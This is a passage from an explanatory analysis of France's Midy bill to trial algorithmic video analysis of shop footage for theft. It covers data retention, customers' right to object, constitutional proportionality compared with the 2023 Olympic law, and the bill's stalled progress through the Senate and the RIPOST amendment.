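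The register would provide some of the missing evidence about errors. If staff noted whether each alert led to a recovered product, a harmless explanation or no action, an evaluator could estimate what share of alerts were correct. But the register would not record thefts that the software missed, and a shopkeeper who dismissed an alert while serving a customer might never know whether the alert was correct.

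### Conditions that would change less

Veesion says its product already meets the condition on biometrics because it doesn't recognise anyone. Martin argued that the condition contradicts the rest of the bill, because filming bodies, postures and gestures is itself biometrics. But the bill places the software under the GDPR, whose definition of biometric data probably doesn't cover gesture analysis. The Olympic law also excluded biometric processing, and operators still used software that detected people who had fallen.

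The proposed law's requirement for human control would also change little, because a person already decides what to do about an alert. The proposal adds that an alert alone can't justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. It doesn't require the reviewer to look at more than the clip, although doing so would do more to catch mistakes.

Restricting the software to detecting theft would still let shops use it on employees, because the text refers to theft in general, not only theft by customers.

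The text is unclear about the clips. On 16 February Midy asked Saulignac to withdraw amendments on where and how long shops store data, saying that the bill already prohibited the software from storing images. The adopted text does not explicitly ban this. It restricts the analysis to live footage and allows the software to produce only an alert, but it also requires automatic recording of alerts. If the decree treated Veesion's clip as part of the alert, shops could continue much as they do now. If it allowed only a signal telling the shopkeeper to look at the screen, as Midy described to the law committee, Veesion would have to redesign its product.

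Saulignac proposed that shops delete the data after 48 hours, or 72 after an incident, unless a court asked for it. The government opposed this, and the Assembly rejected it. He also wanted suppliers to ensure decent conditions for the workers abroad who help build the software. He said some of them earn less than €100 a month. Midy said the bill already covered this, without explaining how. The closest provision requires suppliers to process training data fairly and ethically, but does not mention pay or working conditions.

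The bill also does not resolve the CNIL's main legal problem with current use, which is that customers cannot effectively object to the analysis. Midy had planned to remove the right to object in the bill, but he told the Assembly that the CNIL had considered it cleaner to do this by regulation, as the government had done for the Olympics. Chatelain proposed confirming the right instead, which would probably have made the software unusable. The Assembly rejected her amendment, and the adopted text applies the GDPR. Shops would face the same difficulty as today until a decree restricted the right.

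Sabrina Sebaihi, an Ecologist deputy, tried in her first amendment to make each application show a "real, demonstrated and documented" benefit instead of an expected one. Midy replied that the evaluation committee would provide the evidence. That was a reasonable answer, since an experiment has little purpose if applicants must already know its result. But under the adopted text, a prefect would have to weigh customers' privacy against a benefit that nobody has measured, and the figures in the application would often come from the supplier.

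Her second amendment would have allowed the software only as a last resort, after a shop had tried guards, mirrors or a better layout. The adopted text does not include this rule. The rule would have supplied some of the evidence of necessity that the Constitutional Council may look for.

### The constitutional difficulty

The Olympic law allowed software to analyse live footage at sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Opponents referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which upheld the experiment on 17 May 2023. According to Midy's report, the Council relied on several safeguards, including that the law reserved the software for events with a particular risk of serious harm to public order and excluded its use against risks to property.

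Midy copied many of the other safeguards, including public notice, human control and the ban on facial recognition, but the bill differs from the Olympic framework on some of the points that the Council cited. Agnès Firmin Le Bodo, of Horizons, nonetheless told the Assembly that the committee had reproduced that framework identically and so guaranteed that the bill was constitutional.

| | Olympic law | Midy bill as adopted |
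|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing terrorism and serious harm to people | Preventing theft |
| Where | Certain events, their surroundings and public transport serving them | Shops at particular risk of theft, anywhere in France |
| Who acts on alerts | Police, gendarmes, fire services and transport security | Trained shop staff or guards |
| Longest authorisation | One month | Until the end of 2027 |
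| If the risk disappears | The prefect can end the authorisation immediately | No express rule |

The Olympic law that the Council examined already limited the software's use to terrorism and serious threats to public order, and the Council found that, with all its safeguards, the law respected privacy. The Council did not have to decide whether Parliament could ever allow the software for another purpose, so Chatelain goes too far in concluding that it reserved the technology for those threats. Still, the exclusion of property counted in the Olympic law's favour, and the Midy bill lacks that advantage.

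Saulignac objected on grounds of proportionality. He argued that an exceptional threat to human life had justified the Olympic experiment, and that the Council would not treat the theft of goods as equally serious.

Midy agreed that the two aims were different, but said the intrusion was too, because people can avoid a shop but not a public street. This is the supporters' best answer, but it doesn't fully distinguish the proposal from the Olympic law, which also covered concerts and sports events that people could choose not to attend. The Council still cited the seriousness of the risk as one of its reasons for upholding that law.

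An older decision helps the supporters more. In January 1995 the Council accepted that Parliament could let public authorities authorise ordinary cameras in places open to the public, including shops exposed to theft, if the law protected individual freedoms. Preventing theft can therefore justify some surveillance, but it is not settled whether it can justify automatic analysis of every customer, which the CNIL and the Conseil d'État treat as different from filming.

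Supporters also point out that the bill creates an experiment. Article 37-1 of the constitution allows a law to include experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration. Midy argued that his bill met both conditions and didn't need to limit the area as well. He was right about the wording, but the size of the area can still affect whether the intrusion is proportionate. Lenormand said that a national trial looked like general use under another name.

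To meet that objection, Boudié had proposed limiting the trial to France's 34 international tourist zones and ten *départements* with high levels of property crime, at least one of them overseas. Thousands of shops could still have taken part. The government left the decision to the Assembly, which rejected the idea after Midy said it would reduce the experiment too much.

The Council could uphold the adopted text, but there is a substantial risk that it will find it unconstitutional. Theft is a weaker justification than terrorism, and the text would apply nationwide, with authorisations that can last many times longer than those under the Olympic law. Parliament could reduce this risk without abandoning the bill's purpose by setting shorter authorisations, expressly allowing prefects to withdraw them when the risk of theft falls, and requiring shops to try less intrusive measures first.

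### The second attempt, in the RIPOST bill

A bill proposed by members of parliament can wait a long time to get on the Senate's agenda. On 2 July 2026, Midy and his allies tried to avoid that wait by filing the text as amendment 844 to the RIPOST bill, which the Senate had already examined. The amendment had almost 90 signatories, including the former prime ministers Gabriel Attal and Élisabeth Borne. Boudié also signed, although the amendment still covered the whole country.

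The later bill repeated the February text almost word for word, including the deadlines, even though five months had passed. Its explanatory statement called the Olympic experiment a success, whereas the evaluation committee found that it had limited but real value. The statement also argued that preventing theft would make shops more peaceful for customers, in line with the bill's aim of protecting public tranquillity.

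That argument mattered legally because the constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link with the bill it changes, and the Constitutional Council strikes out provisions without one. In 2025 it struck out an extension of the Olympic experiment that Parliament had added to a law on transport security. The shop provision had some connection with RIPOST, which also dealt with private security. At the 10 July sitting where deputies considered amendment 844, they also voted 34 to 19 to restore an article letting armed private guards work with dogs, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du vendredi 10 juillet 2026* (2026).

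The Assembly adopted amendment 844, but the Senate had not voted for the shop provision. When the two houses disagree on a bill, a joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators can negotiate a common text. Both houses then vote on that text, which they can amend only with the government's agreement. The committee removed the shop provision, and its text came before deputies on 21 July, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026) records. By then Midy's allies had little chance of restoring the provision.

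The committee probably left the provision out for two practical reasons. Keeping it would have required senators to accept a contested text that their own law committee had held since February, and would have given opponents another part of the law to challenge before the Constitutional Council. These reasons don't establish why each member of the committee wanted it removed.

RIPOST extended the separate experiment in public places to 2030, but the extension concerns surveillance by public authorities for security purposes, so shopkeepers can't use it to look for theft. Lawmakers also disagreed over its terms. An amendment from the UDR group, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have restored the Senate's wording, under which permission to analyse footage from certain buildings lasted as long as the camera permit, up to five years. The final law instead set a renewable term of three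 months.

### What remains before the Senate

The Midy bill has made no known progress since it was referred to the Senate's law committee on 16 February 2026. The July amendment also suggests that the bill had stalled, since its supporters probably wouldn't have needed another route if the Senate had been about to vote.

Senate bill no. 609 is a separate proposal. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), the bill's sponsors filed it on 12 May 2026 and it went to the same committee that day, which is also its last known step. Its title refers to extending algorithmic video surveillance generally, so it appears to go well beyond a temporary trial in shops. Chatelain and Saulignac also told the Assembly that a bill identical to Midy's original had reached the Senate at about the same time as his, which they took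 as a sign of lobbying.

The Senate could still take up the Midy bill, but its dates have become a problem. After the Olympic law took effect in May 2023, the government needed 101 days to issue the decree listing the events the software could detect. If the Midy bill became law on 31 January 2027 and its decree took as long, the decree would appear around 12 May, less than five months before the evaluation report was due. The certifying body would still have to test the software, and prefects would have to approve each shop, so the evaluators might have only a few weeks of data.

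Julien Rancoule of the National Rally had warned about this on 2 February, when he proposed an end date of 2029. He pointed out that nobody knew when the Senate would examine the bill or how long the decrees would take. A useful trial would now require the Senate to change the dates and the Assembly to approve the new version.
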